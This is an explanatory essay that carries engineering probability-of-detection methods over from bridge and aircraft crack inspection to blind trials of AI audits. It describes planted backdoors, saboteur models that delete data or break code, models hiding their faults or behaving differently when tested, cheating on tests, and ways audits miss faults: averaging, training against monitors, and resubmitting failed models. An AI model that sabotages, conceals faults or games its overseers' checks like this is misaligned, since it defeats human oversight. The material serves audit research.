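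Signals carry more information than hits and misses. Hit/miss data treats a crack that barely clears the threshold the same as one that clears it easily, so 40 cracks with recorded signals can be as informative as 60 recorded only as hits or misses. Using signals requires stronger assumptions. The data must follow a straight line and scatter evenly around it, with normal, uncorrelated errors. The Department of Defense warns that if any of these assumptions is false, the software may still draw a curve, but the curve will be wrong.

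The noise also needs careful measurement. In one of the handbook's worked examples, engineers use eight noise readings to estimate that 11% of sites without flaws would exceed the threshold. With more readings, the estimate falls to about 7%. Either rate is too high for a useful inspection, so the engineers would have to reconsider the threshold, and changing it would also shift the POD curve.

### The 90/95 size and 29 hits in a row

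Engineers often reduce the curve to *a*₉₀, the size with a 90% chance of detection. The fitted value is a best estimate, and in about half of all trials it is smaller than the true one, which is dangerous if somebody uses it to decide how long a part can fly before the next inspection. Engineers therefore report *a*₉₀/₉₅, a more cautious figure that would exceed the true *a*₉₀ in 95% of similar trials. On a plot, it is the size at which the lower 95% confidence bound of the curve reaches 90%. The Department of Defense calls *a*₉₀/₉₅ a de facto design criterion. It is one example of a *detection floor*, the smallest fault that an audit finds with a stated probability and confidence. Testing more cracks brings *a*₉₀/₉₅ down towards *a*₉₀, and the Department of Defense says that 120 hit/miss results give a noticeably smaller figure than 60.

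Engineers can also demonstrate 90/95 at a single size, without fitting a curve, by showing that the inspection finds 29 out of 29 cracks of that size. An inspection that finds exactly 90% of such cracks has a 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, chance of passing this test, and a worse inspection has a lower chance. With 28 cracks the chance would be 5.2%, so 29 is the smallest number that keeps it below 5%.

If the inspection misses one crack, the calculation has to include every result at least that good. The chance of no more than one miss in *n* cracks, at a true rate of 90%, is

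0.9ⁿ + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

If a trial allows one miss, an inspection that finds only 90% of cracks has about a 20% chance of passing with 29 cracks, far above the 5% limit. That chance falls to 5.2% with 45 cracks and 4.8% with 46, so the trial needs at least 45 hits out of 46. Allowing two misses raises the number of cracks needed to 61.

The organisers have to choose the number of cracks and the number of permitted misses in advance. Suppose they plan to use 29 cracks and allow no misses, see one miss, and then add 17 more cracks to reach 46. An inspection with a true rate of 90% can now pass either by finding all of the first 29 or by missing only one of the 46, and its chance of passing rises from 4.7% to 7.2%. Repeating a failed trial until it succeeds is worse. When a contractor's system fails, the Department of Defense instead expects the contractor to look for the cause and propose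 a remedy before testing again.

The 29-of-29 test also fails many good inspections. An inspection that finds 95% of cracks has only a 23% chance of finding 29 in a row, and one that finds 99% fails a quarter of the time. The result doesn't apply to smaller cracks, and it applies to larger ones only if they are at least as easy to find. The 29 cracks must be different ones. Egler and colleagues' agent flagged each of its eight faulty models at least once in 20 runs, but eight out of eight shows, with 95% confidence, only that this 20-run procedure catches at least 69% of similar models, because 0.69⁸ is about 0.05.

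The same arithmetic applies to false calls. The Department of Defense asks for at least 100 sound sites when the false-call rate has to be under 1%. But 100 sites without a false call show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 such sites.

### Inspectors on real bridges

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) tested how reliably inspectors find damage by eye. It gave 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies ten tasks on seven bridges. FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) reports the results of the trial, the first comprehensive study since national inspection standards began in 1971.

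In one task, 44 inspectors each had up to two hours and the use of a lift to examine part of a bridge's steelwork up close. Some of the welded details had signs of small cracks. The inspectors had more than 300 chances in total to report one and made 12 correct reports, a detection rate of at most 4%. Seven of the inspectors made all 12. On another bridge, 3 of 42 inspectors found a crack indication that the organisers had planted at a small weld.

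Most of the inspectors knew what might be wrong, since 57% had mentioned fatigue cracks when asked what problems they would expect on such a bridge. Their methods explain the results better than a lack of knowledge does. About 40% gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look, and 42% did not use a flashlight. The inspectors believed they had been about 0.6 m from the welds on average, but the observers put the distance at about 1.2 m. One inspector declined the lift and used binoculars.

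The trial did not produce a POD curve, and its 4% applies only to cracks about as small as these. But it shows why the Department of Defense wants several inspectors picked at random. Testing only one inspector from the group of seven would have suggested that the method works some of the time, while testing only one of the other 37 would have suggested that it never does. Inspectors who found small defects on one bridge were also more likely to find them on another, so a second look by the same inspector would probably have added little.

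Judgments of overall condition varied too. The inspectors rated the main parts of each bridge from 0 to 9, and each part received four or five different ratings on average. FHWA predicts that 68% of ratings by American inspectors would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. The inspectors also avoided both ends of the scale, rating parts in good condition too low and parts in poor condition too high.

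In another task, 22 teams mapped the places where a concrete bridge deck had split into layers below the surface, mostly by dragging a chain across it and listening. FHWA staff had found that 19% of the deck was split. The teams' average was 13%, and only five teams came within five percentage points of that figure of 19%. Some of the error may come from the trial's rules, which kept teams from marking the deck and required them to draw their maps on unlined paper.

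When FHWA overlaid the maps, 69% of the deck had been marked as split by at least one team. This is the OR rule from the previous section applied to 22 testers, whose false flags add up. The area marked by at least five teams was 21% of the deck, close to the true figure and in roughly the right places. A similar rule might work well for an auditor combining many flawed tests, but FHWA could tell that five was a good cut-off only because it already knew where the deck was split.

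### Curves for an AI crack detector

Aircraft engineers apply the same kind of trial to software that reads inspection data. In *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, Lindgren (2023), of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes an automated method that went through a POD study before the Air Force deployed it in 2004. He argues that machine-learning tools need this kind of statistical evidence, as well as human inspectors to check data quality and handle unusual results. In his tests on synthetic data, neural networks trained on few examples made some very large errors even when the data contained no noise, which he compares to missing a large flaw.

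*Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues, August 2026) fitted POD curves to the results of a neural network that looks for cracks in photographs. The aim was to let bridge engineers compare the network with human inspection, which the scores that computer scientists usually report don't allow. The paper cites an earlier case study in which a crack-detection program was about 90% accurate but labelled most surface irregularities as cracks.

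Kompanets and colleagues tested the detector on 239 photographs in which inspectors' marks on the steel showed the length of the crack, and trained it on other photographs. The detector gives each suspected crack a confidence score from 0 to 1. The errors in these scores don't follow a normal distribution, so the researchers could not use the method for continuous signals and turned the scores into hits and misses instead. With a very low threshold of 0.01, the detector missed 10% of the cracks and raised false alarms in 20% of the images. They chose a low threshold because a missed crack may be dangerous, while a human, as the next layer of inspection, can easily dismiss a false alarm.

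The fit gave *b*₀ = −1.890 and *b*₁ = 0.858, with length in millimetres. The table compares the resulting curve with two curves for human inspectors. Campbell and colleagues fitted one to a 2019 trial on steel bridge specimens. The other comes from guidance by the certification company DNV GL, which rests partly on expert opinion.

| Crack length | AI detector | Inspectors (Campbell) | Inspectors (DNV GL) |
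|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 62% | 57% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 300 mm | 95% | over 99% | 88% |

The detector does better than both human curves for cracks up to about 150 mm and falls between them for longer ones. Kompanets and colleagues suggest that the software may classify a very long crack as background, because the photograph has to take in so much of the bridge. They point out that the longest cracks in Campbell's trial were under 150 mm, so the "over 99%" is an extrapolation. Campbell's curve is also doubtful for very short cracks. Its formula uses length instead of the logarithm of length, and gives a 38% chance of finding a crack of almost no length.

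The detector's curve is very flat. The detector has a 50% chance of finding a 9 mm crack, but the chance reaches 90% only at about 117 mm, 13 times that length. In the invented example with *b*₁ = 3, the crack only had to be about twice as long to go from 50% to 90%. A flat curve suggests that something besides length strongly affects whether the detector finds a crack.

Image resolution is one such factor. When Kompanets and colleagues added the number of pixels per millimetre to the model, the fit improved far more than chance would explain. Under the new model, the detector finds a 50 mm crack 32% of the time at 0.5 pixels per millimetre, 76% at 3 and 95% at 17. They conclude that the detector needs more than 3 pixels per millimetre to beat human inspectors, so a drone with a typical camera has to fly within about 3 metres of the steel.

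The comparison with human inspectors probably favors the detector. The photographs came from routine inspections, and someone had already found and marked each of the 239 cracks. The trial therefore can't show how well the detector finds cracks that people overlook, which is where a bridge owner would most want help. The marks may also have helped the detector, which could have learned to look for them from other marked photographs in the collection. Because all 239 photographs contain a crack, the trial also provides little evidence of how often the detector would raise an alarm on sound steel. An independent trial could address all three problems by having the detector and a group of inspectors examine the same unmarked specimens, including sound ones.

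## Building a test set of AI systems with known faults

Like trials of crack inspections, trials of AI audits need a *reference set*, a collection of AI systems whose faults, or lack of them, the organisers already know. Organisers rarely know which faults a system has developed by accident, so they usually make their own by training an ordinary model to misbehave in a chosen way. Researchers call a model with such a *planted fault* a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study to learn about other species.

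### Building the set

Organisers start by defining each class of fault, which can be difficult. From 2020, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI, whose organisers built 19,264 models and planted trojans in about half of them. A trojan is a hidden trigger, such as a red shape on a traffic sign that makes an image classifier mistake the sign for a different one. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, explain that a network that keeps misclassifying one kind of image may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained. False flags were a major problem throughout the programme, and many of them came from ordinary errors. The organisers therefore tried to make every model as accurate as possible, so that the trojan would be the main difference between the faulty models and the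 rest.

The next step is to plant each fault at several strengths. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Every version got the same questions and the same amount of training. Kaplan then measured how far each version had shifted on other subjects, such as whether it would seek more resources or access than its task required.

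Kaplan also tested his measurements on unchanged models by asking each version every question twice and comparing the two sets of answers, which should differ only by chance. On the self-interest questions, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, as expected by chance. From the noise he calculated the smallest shift that his test would detect 80% of the time, which is a detection floor as described in the previous section. It was about 3 percentage points for a model that nearly always answered well, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving the floor takes four times as many questions.

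Organisers also need to check that the planted fault appears when it should and not otherwise. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in a model that answers medical exam questions, including a bias towards low doses for Asian patients. They tested each model on cases that mentioned the relevant trait and on matching cases without it. The matching cases are needed because a model that chose low doses for everyone would have a different fault from the intended one.

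The sound models used as controls should resemble the faulty ones in everything except the fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five faulty models with a control trained on the same user questions, but always with sound answers. An untouched model would be a poor control, because fine-tuning has side effects of its own. One of Kaplan's models refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 79% after training on correct medical advice alone, although with only 35 requests the difference could be noise. With untouched controls, an audit could score well just by detecting fine-tuning, which would not help the company with 1,000 versions, because all of them are fine-tuned.

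Even a carefully built control may have a fault nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that ordinary models can develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. An auditor who reports one of these has found a real fault, but the report will count as a false flag in the trial.

Under the Department of Defense's advice for hit-or-miss trials, the company's reference set would have at least 60 faulty models and 180 sound ones. With 60 faulty models, its estimate of the screen's 80% detection rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If it divided the 60 among five classes of fault, the margin for each class would be about 23 points. Even a set this size is expensive to build with large models. TrojAI's biggest set of small text classifiers had 2,664 models, while its biggest set of large language models had 147.

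The organisers then hide the labels and hold some systems back. TrojAI released one group of models for developing detectors and kept another on its own servers, where it ran the competing teams' software. For most rounds it also set aside a third group. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their auditing tools on 12 of their 56 models, which covered six of the 14 hidden behaviours. Another 12 models have the same six behaviours, planted or concealed differently, so only the remaining 32 can show how well the tools work on kinds of fault they weren't tuned for. Holding back whole classes of fault is the better test, since an auditor can't expect the next fault to belong to a familiar class.

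### What could stand for crack size

Crack length is a good scale because engineers can measure it without using the inspection they are testing, and because longer cracks are usually easier to find and more dangerous. No property of an AI fault meets all three conditions.

The most natural candidate is how often the fault appears. If it appears in 10% of answers, 29 independent answers have a 95% chance of including at least one example, by the same arithmetic as the 29-crack test. But the frequency depends on the questions and on the model's settings. For example, one of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and operators can switch this off. The table shows how many percentage points lower its share of sound answers on self-interest was than that of a control he had trained only on correct advice.

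| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall with reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Fall with reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

The model with 75% harmful training looks sound with reasoning on and badly faulty with it off. The amount of harmful training can't be used to measure the fault's size either, because amounts up to 75% have almost no visible effect with reasoning on.

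Another candidate is the narrowness of the trigger. One behaviour in *AuditBench* is to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. If one ordinary conversation in 1,000 involved such a researcher, an auditor who sampled 1,000 conversations would have a 63% chance of including at least one such conversation. An auditor who thought of posing as an Anthropic researcher might need only a few conversations, so narrowness depends on what the auditor thinks to try. Triggers of different kinds also have no common unit. Some TrojAI triggers worked only in one part of an image and others only in one colour, and it isn't obvious which condition is narrower.

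The harm a fault does matters most to whoever relies on the audit, but it is a poor guide to how easy the fault is to find. Constant flattery does modest harm and shows up in most conversations, while an act of sabotage may appear in a few transcripts out of thousands. Harm is also hard to grade. The AI classifier Kaplan used recognised only 77% of a set of medical answers written to be harmful. Harm is more useful for deciding how small a fault the audit must catch in each class.

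The last candidate is how strongly the model denies its fault. Organisers train some test models to conceal their behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often each of theirs still admitted to it. Denial hinders only auditors who ask the model about itself. The *AuditBench* models that flatter users or promote themselves rarely confess, but an investigator agent found them reliably because they showed these behaviours in ordinary conversation.

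Wang and colleagues tried a similar measure, the share of biased answers in which the model's written reasoning openly used the bias. It had a rank correlation of 0.79 with how well their auditing agent did using ordinary questioning. But the agent could read the same reasoning, so this is close to measuring a fault by how often auditors detect it.

The practical approach is probably to draw a separate curve for each class of fault, with frequency on the horizontal axis, and to state the questions and settings used to produce it. Organisers can then vary the trigger or the degree of denial separately, much as Kompanets and colleagues added image resolution to their curve for bridge cracks. Pooling the classes can hide a fault completely. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of the seven clearly had.

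### Lessons from mutation testing and notches

Software engineers have planted faults for decades to find out how good their tests are. In *mutation testing*, a program makes small changes to the source code, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", and engineers count how many of the altered copies, or mutants, the tests catch. Some changes make no difference to what the code does, and no test could catch these "equivalent" mutants. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) gives the corrected formula:

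mutation score = mutants caught ÷ (mutants created − equivalent mutants)

If tests catch 135 of 200 mutants, the score is 67.5%, but it rises to 75% if 20 of the 200 are equivalent and are left out. The AI counterpart of an equivalent mutant is a model that went through the training but didn't pick up the fault. Organisers should remove such models from the set, but only after testing them in every setting that users will have. With reasoning on, Kaplan's 75% model would have looked as if it didn't have the fault.

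The choice of denominator can matter a lot. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports a score of 26% for one set of tests when it counts mutants in code that the tests never run, and 41% when it leaves them out. An AI auditor could likewise raise a detection rate by leaving out faults whose triggers the audit never tried. Those faults belong in the denominator, because a company that relies on the audit will still be exposed to them.

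Software engineers disagree about whether mutants predict anything about real bugs. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites work that found carefully chosen mutants to be a good guide to whether tests detect real faults, and a later study by Patterson and colleagues that concluded mutants may not be a good substitute. According to *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Papadakis and colleagues found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and the detection of real faults after they controlled for the number of tests. Larger sets of tests catch more mutants and more real faults, which makes the two look more closely related than they are. AI audits have the same problem, since an audit with more questions will tend to find more planted faults and more real ones. AI auditors also have few confirmed natural faults to compare with, whereas software engineers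 have records of real bugs.

Engineers who inspect metal faced a similar choice between easy and realistic test specimens. They grow real cracks in the metal, even though a notch is quicker to cut to an exact size. Most planted AI faults are more like notches, which are easier to make but less realistic.

### Are planted faults realistic?

The main objection to reference sets is that planted faults may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. There is good evidence that they can be too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on a single narrow topic. When both versions read unrelated web text, the difference in their internal activity on the first five tokens often revealed the topic. An AI agent with this information was more than twice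 as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes the model learned the planted behaviour less well.

How easy a planted fault is to detect depends heavily on how organisers plant it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk showed it about equally often, mostly within 6 percentage points, and then tried to detect it with four tools that read a model's internals. The quirks were much easier to detect in some versions than in others, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the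 underlying model. One method came closer to how a real fault develops. The researchers altered part of the data from one model's original training and repeated that stage, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else it learned there. The quirk was often harder to detect in these models than in those where it was added afterwards.

Planting a fault can also make it harder to find if the process damages the model. Wang and colleagues examined 80 published test models that had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation, and retrained them with a gentler method. The more general ability a model recovered, the better a tool for reading its internals tended to become at revealing its hidden rule. But among the medical models they built themselves, racial bias was easier to detect in models that were more accurate, while gender bias was harder to detect in models that conversed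 better. These correlations give no general rule for correcting a measured detection rate.

The usual argument for planted faults is that natural ones are worse for a trial. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that nobody can be sure which models have natural faults, and that other differences between models are hard to control for. These are good reasons to use planted faults, but they don't show that a detection rate measured on planted faults also holds for natural ones.

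There is a stronger reply when the planted fault closely resembles the real one. The company with 1,000 fine-tuned versions is worried about customers who train its model on harmful data, and researchers plant faults the same way. The company also has the original model to compare with, so the traces that Minder and colleagues found would help it in practice. But for a developer worried about a goal its model picked up during months of training, the same traces make the trial too easy.

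Szablewski and colleagues found that the best auditing tool can change with how the organisers planted the fault. This weakens the argument that planted faults can at least be used to compare tools because a bias in the set would affect every tool similarly. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models made in many ways. In their study, average success was 51% on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. An auditor who has to quote one figure from such a spread should choose the lowest, and even that may be too high for natural faults.

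Organisers can also compare each test model with the model it came from. Wang and colleagues suggest checking that the test model still knows as much and converses as well, and that its writing and internal activity look normal. They warn that these checks only approximate realism and that people could optimise for them.

### When models recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently as a result. It can make the detection rate measured in a trial higher or lower than the rate in the field, depending on which models notice they are being tested.

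Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers. When the researchers deleted the parts of its reasoning that mentioned a possible test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted mentions of a possible test, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. If the first pair of rates applied independently to each test scenario, an audit with ten scenarios would have a 76% chance of observing covert misbehaviour at least once with the model's reasoning unaltered, and a 94% chance with the mentions of a test deleted.

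Reading the model's reasoning does not fully solve this. Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies and wants more access to them, cites Anthropic's finding that its model Mythos Preview wrote about being tested 0.8% of the time but showed internal signs of awareness 6.5% of the time. Better scenarios may not solve it either. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test.

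The evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether a model recognises a test. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. In his own trial, the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much change as the others. But his models were small, and he also cites evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests. A detection rate from a reference set of small models could therefore overstate detection in the largest ones. Organisers could include test models that behave well only when they recognise a test, which Hua and colleagues have shown is possible, and report the detection rate for them separately.

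### When developers train against the audit

A detection rate also stops holding when developers use the audit to shape their models. Suppose only 10% of a developer's ideas for training a model produce a sound one, and a test at the end of training passes 90% of sound models and fails 90% of faulty ones. Of 100 candidates, 9 of the 10 sound models and 9 of the 90 faulty ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being sound.

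Now suppose the developer penalises the model during training whenever it fails the test. If a small adjustment is enough to make a faulty model pass, training is likely to find it. If it does, every model passes and only 10% of them are sound, the same share as without a test. The test's detection rate has dropped from 90% to zero, although the test itself hasn't changed.

The 50% therefore applies only if the developer discards each model that fails and picks another idea at random. Real developers usually look at the results and choose the next idea accordingly, which puts them somewhere between the two cases. The calculation also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that all of them work with 10% probability and none do with 90% probability. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will always get one eventually, so the chance that it is sound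 is only 10%. Retrying in this way is the same mistake as repeating a failed crack trial until it succeeds, so developers should report how many candidates failed before one passed.

Kaplan describes two experiments in which training had this effect. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its written reasoning, and the model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a misaligned model more safety training on chat-style prompts, after which it looked fine in chat tests but still misbehaved when acting as an agent. The second experiment shows that ordinary safety training can have this effect if it resembles the test questions, even when nobody is trying to beat the audit.

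Customers could get a faulty version past the company's audit by resubmitting it, without training against the audit. The layered audit detects 72% of faulty versions, so each one has a 28% chance of passing. If a customer slightly alters a faulty version and resubmits it after every rejection, and the audit judges each attempt independently, the chance of passing within three attempts is 1 − 0.72³, or 63%. The company can reduce this chance by restricting resubmissions and by telling customers only that a version failed, not which questions it failed on.

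## What blind trials of AI audits have detected

In a blind trial, the organisers know which systems are faulty and the auditors don't. AI researchers usually call this an auditing game. A red team plants the faults, a blue team looks for them, and the organisers check the answers. Most trials so far have been small. In some, the auditors only had to pick out the faulty models, while in others they knew a model was faulty and had to work out what was wrong with it.

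### A layered audit with three saboteurs

In the trial that most resembles a layered audit of real models, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's pre-release checks would catch a model that was trying to sabotage the company. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. The saboteurs deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers, mostly when the work was Anthropic's. The researchers did not train them to evade an audit. The trial also included two sound models, the version the researchers had started from and a copy trained further on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow.

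In the first layer, Anthropic's in-house version of Petri produced and scored about 2,100 transcripts, using the same settings as a real audit. It averaged each model's scores on scales such as "Unprompted Sabotage of Anthropic" and wrote a summary report. In the second layer, Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to read the highest-scoring transcripts and decide which of the five models were saboteurs.

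| What the auditor relied on | Saboteurs found | Sound models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores and the summary report | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| The same, plus a person reading the highest-scoring transcripts | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the sound models. The sound models still worried him a little. One of them, acting as a monitor, had written a clearly false report, but he couldn't find a second example. Treutlein and colleagues say that a real audit would have followed up these red flags, so the sound models would have made some extra work for the company even though neither counts as a false flag.

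Five models are too few to give a precise detection rate, since finding three out of three saboteurs is compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. The trial also tested an easy case, because the saboteurs misbehaved in some coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. However, the automated auditor produced examples of sabotage even from models whose obvious sabotage affected fewer than 1% of ordinary users' coding tasks.

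### How averaging hid the evidence

The automated auditor scored nearly every transcript correctly but lost the evidence of sabotage when it combined the scores. In an invented example, a sound model has 2,100 transcripts, scored from 1 to 10, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A saboteur gets the same scores except in 15 transcripts, where it sabotages something and gets a 9 instead of a 2. Those 15 transcripts raise its average by 15 × 7 ÷ 2,100, or 0.05. The averages of two equally sound models would typically differ by about that much by chance, because the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2 ÷ 2,100), or 0.046. But almost all of the saboteur's 15 highest-scoring transcripts would contain sabotage.

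The summary report had the same problem. Both saboteurs that the agent missed had left clear examples of sabotage, and even statements of intent, but the overall summary omitted them.

The averages were harder to use because all the fine-tuned models, including the sound ones, misbehaved erratically more often than the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic sells. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that this masked the sabotage. They note that the averages alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the sound models had behaved as well as the commercial version. But comparing every model with the commercial version would have made the two sound ones look suspicious too. The agent's score of one out of three therefore depends on the choice of controls. Controls that closely resemble the faulty models, as these did, give a lower and more realistic score.

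A company could have its screen judge each model by its highest scores instead of its average. That would produce false flags, because a sound model with thousands of transcripts will probably get a few high scores by mistake. If one transcript in 1,000 gets an undeserved 9, a sound model with 2,100 transcripts has an 88% chance of at least one. Someone then has to read the transcripts to tell the mistakes from the sabotage, as Bowman did. He found many of the incriminating examples by sorting on a less obvious scale, "Unprompted Bizarre Behavior".

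Averages are still the right tool for detecting a model that does slightly worse work than it could in ways that look like honest mistakes, because such a model may never produce a transcript that is clear evidence against it. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance with what it is capable of, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated auditors do this well.

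### Working out what is wrong

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an earlier trial with a harder task. A red team trained the model Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described 52 invented flaws in reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The red team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. The model exploited the other five too, which suggested that it had learned a general tendency to pursue high scores rather than 47 separate habits. The red team also trained it not to reveal this tendency.

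Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the red team had made it. After some open-ended work, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To succeed, a team had to say that the model was exploiting errors in reward models and list the 52 flaws. Three teams succeeded, and only those three could search a sample of the training data.

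The teams that succeeded did so by finding the small part of the data that described the flaws. One researcher on the fastest team took 90 minutes, using a sparse autoencoder to look for suspicious features. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same query brought up the same documents just as well, so the result was weaker evidence for reading a model's internals than it first seemed. The sparse autoencoder had an advantage when the researchers started from a symptom. For example, searching the data for a chocolate omelette found only recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model flaws.

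Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model, and notes that real training data may not contain a few documents that explain everything. The auditors also knew that the model had a fault, and the organisers told them one of its symptoms. Such hints can make detection much more likely. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors detected a model's secret loyalty more often once they knew whom it favoured, though still only rarely.

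An AI agent can repeat a blind trial from scratch, whereas people can't once they have learned the answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an investigator agent succeeded at the same task 42% of the time. Another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Both results come from Anthropic's own agents on test models that its researchers knew well.

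### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach from one model to 56, with 14 hidden behaviours among them. They gave their investigator agent 13 different sets of tools and ran it 16 times on every model with each set, so each success rate below comes from 896 runs. A run succeeds if one of the agent's ten guesses describes the planted behaviour.

The agent always had ordinary chat, in which it could set the model's instructions and hold long conversations. Most of the extra tools make the model produce text in unusual ways. Text completion has the model continue raw text with no chat format. User sampling has it write the user's next message instead of its own. Prefilling lets the agent choose the first words of the model's answer. The researchers also built automated versions of all three, in which a second AI model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the agent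 gets all the answers.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal values meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

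Used by hand, the three sampling tools added nothing, but automating them raised success by 16 to 22 percentage points.

Detection rates varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. With Petri's transcripts, it identified them in 37 and 41 runs respectively. The agent scored lower overall with the transcripts but found some things that it missed with chat, so an auditor could run both versions and accept a correct answer from either. If their runs err independently, this parallel design would identify the animal-welfare models about 97% of the time and the deferential ones about 74%. It would also allow 20 guesses instead of ten.

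Because the agent gets ten guesses, one that had memorised the list of 14 behaviours would succeed 71% of the time without asking the model anything, a higher rate than any real set of tools achieved. The scores are therefore valid only if the agent does not know the benchmark. The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and anyone who repeats the trial with a newer model should check whether its training data include the published list.

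The 896 runs also come from only 14 behaviours planted in one underlying model, Llama 3.3 70B. As with the repeated inspections of the same cracks discussed earlier, the runs measure very precisely how the agent does on these behaviours but are much less informative about how it would do on others.

The reference set had an unplanned fault. When its makers scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for unexpected behaviour, they found that in 20.3% of them a model had carried on after its own answer and made up the user's reply. They traced this to errors in the training data for one group of models, retrained those models and reran all the experiments. The success rate with chat alone was about 37% in the blog post that Sheshadri and colleagues published in March 2026, close to the 35.5% in the revised paper. But an agent could have mistaken the made-up replies for the hidden behaviour, or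 spent its effort on them. Organisers should probably scan auditors' transcripts for unexpected behaviour before they trust a detection rate.

### Good evidence and poor use of it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They ran it on a fixed set of prompts, gave all the output to an AI model at once and asked it for ten guesses. Some tools that did well in this test didn't help the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

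In two-thirds of the runs that offered a manual text-completion tool, the agent never used it. The automated version reliably revealed a behaviour that a model had learned from written descriptions, but the agent with the manual version found it in only about 15% of runs. The agent also used prefilling badly, often choosing opening words that the model would have written anyway.

A tool can also distract the agent from questions it would otherwise have asked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Trying to make models more honest was worse, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued the false confessions.

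Even an agent with the right evidence may not understand it. One hidden behaviour is cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The same tool worked much better on the models biased against AI regulation. On one of them, it raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, though automated text completion and prefilling each reached 15.

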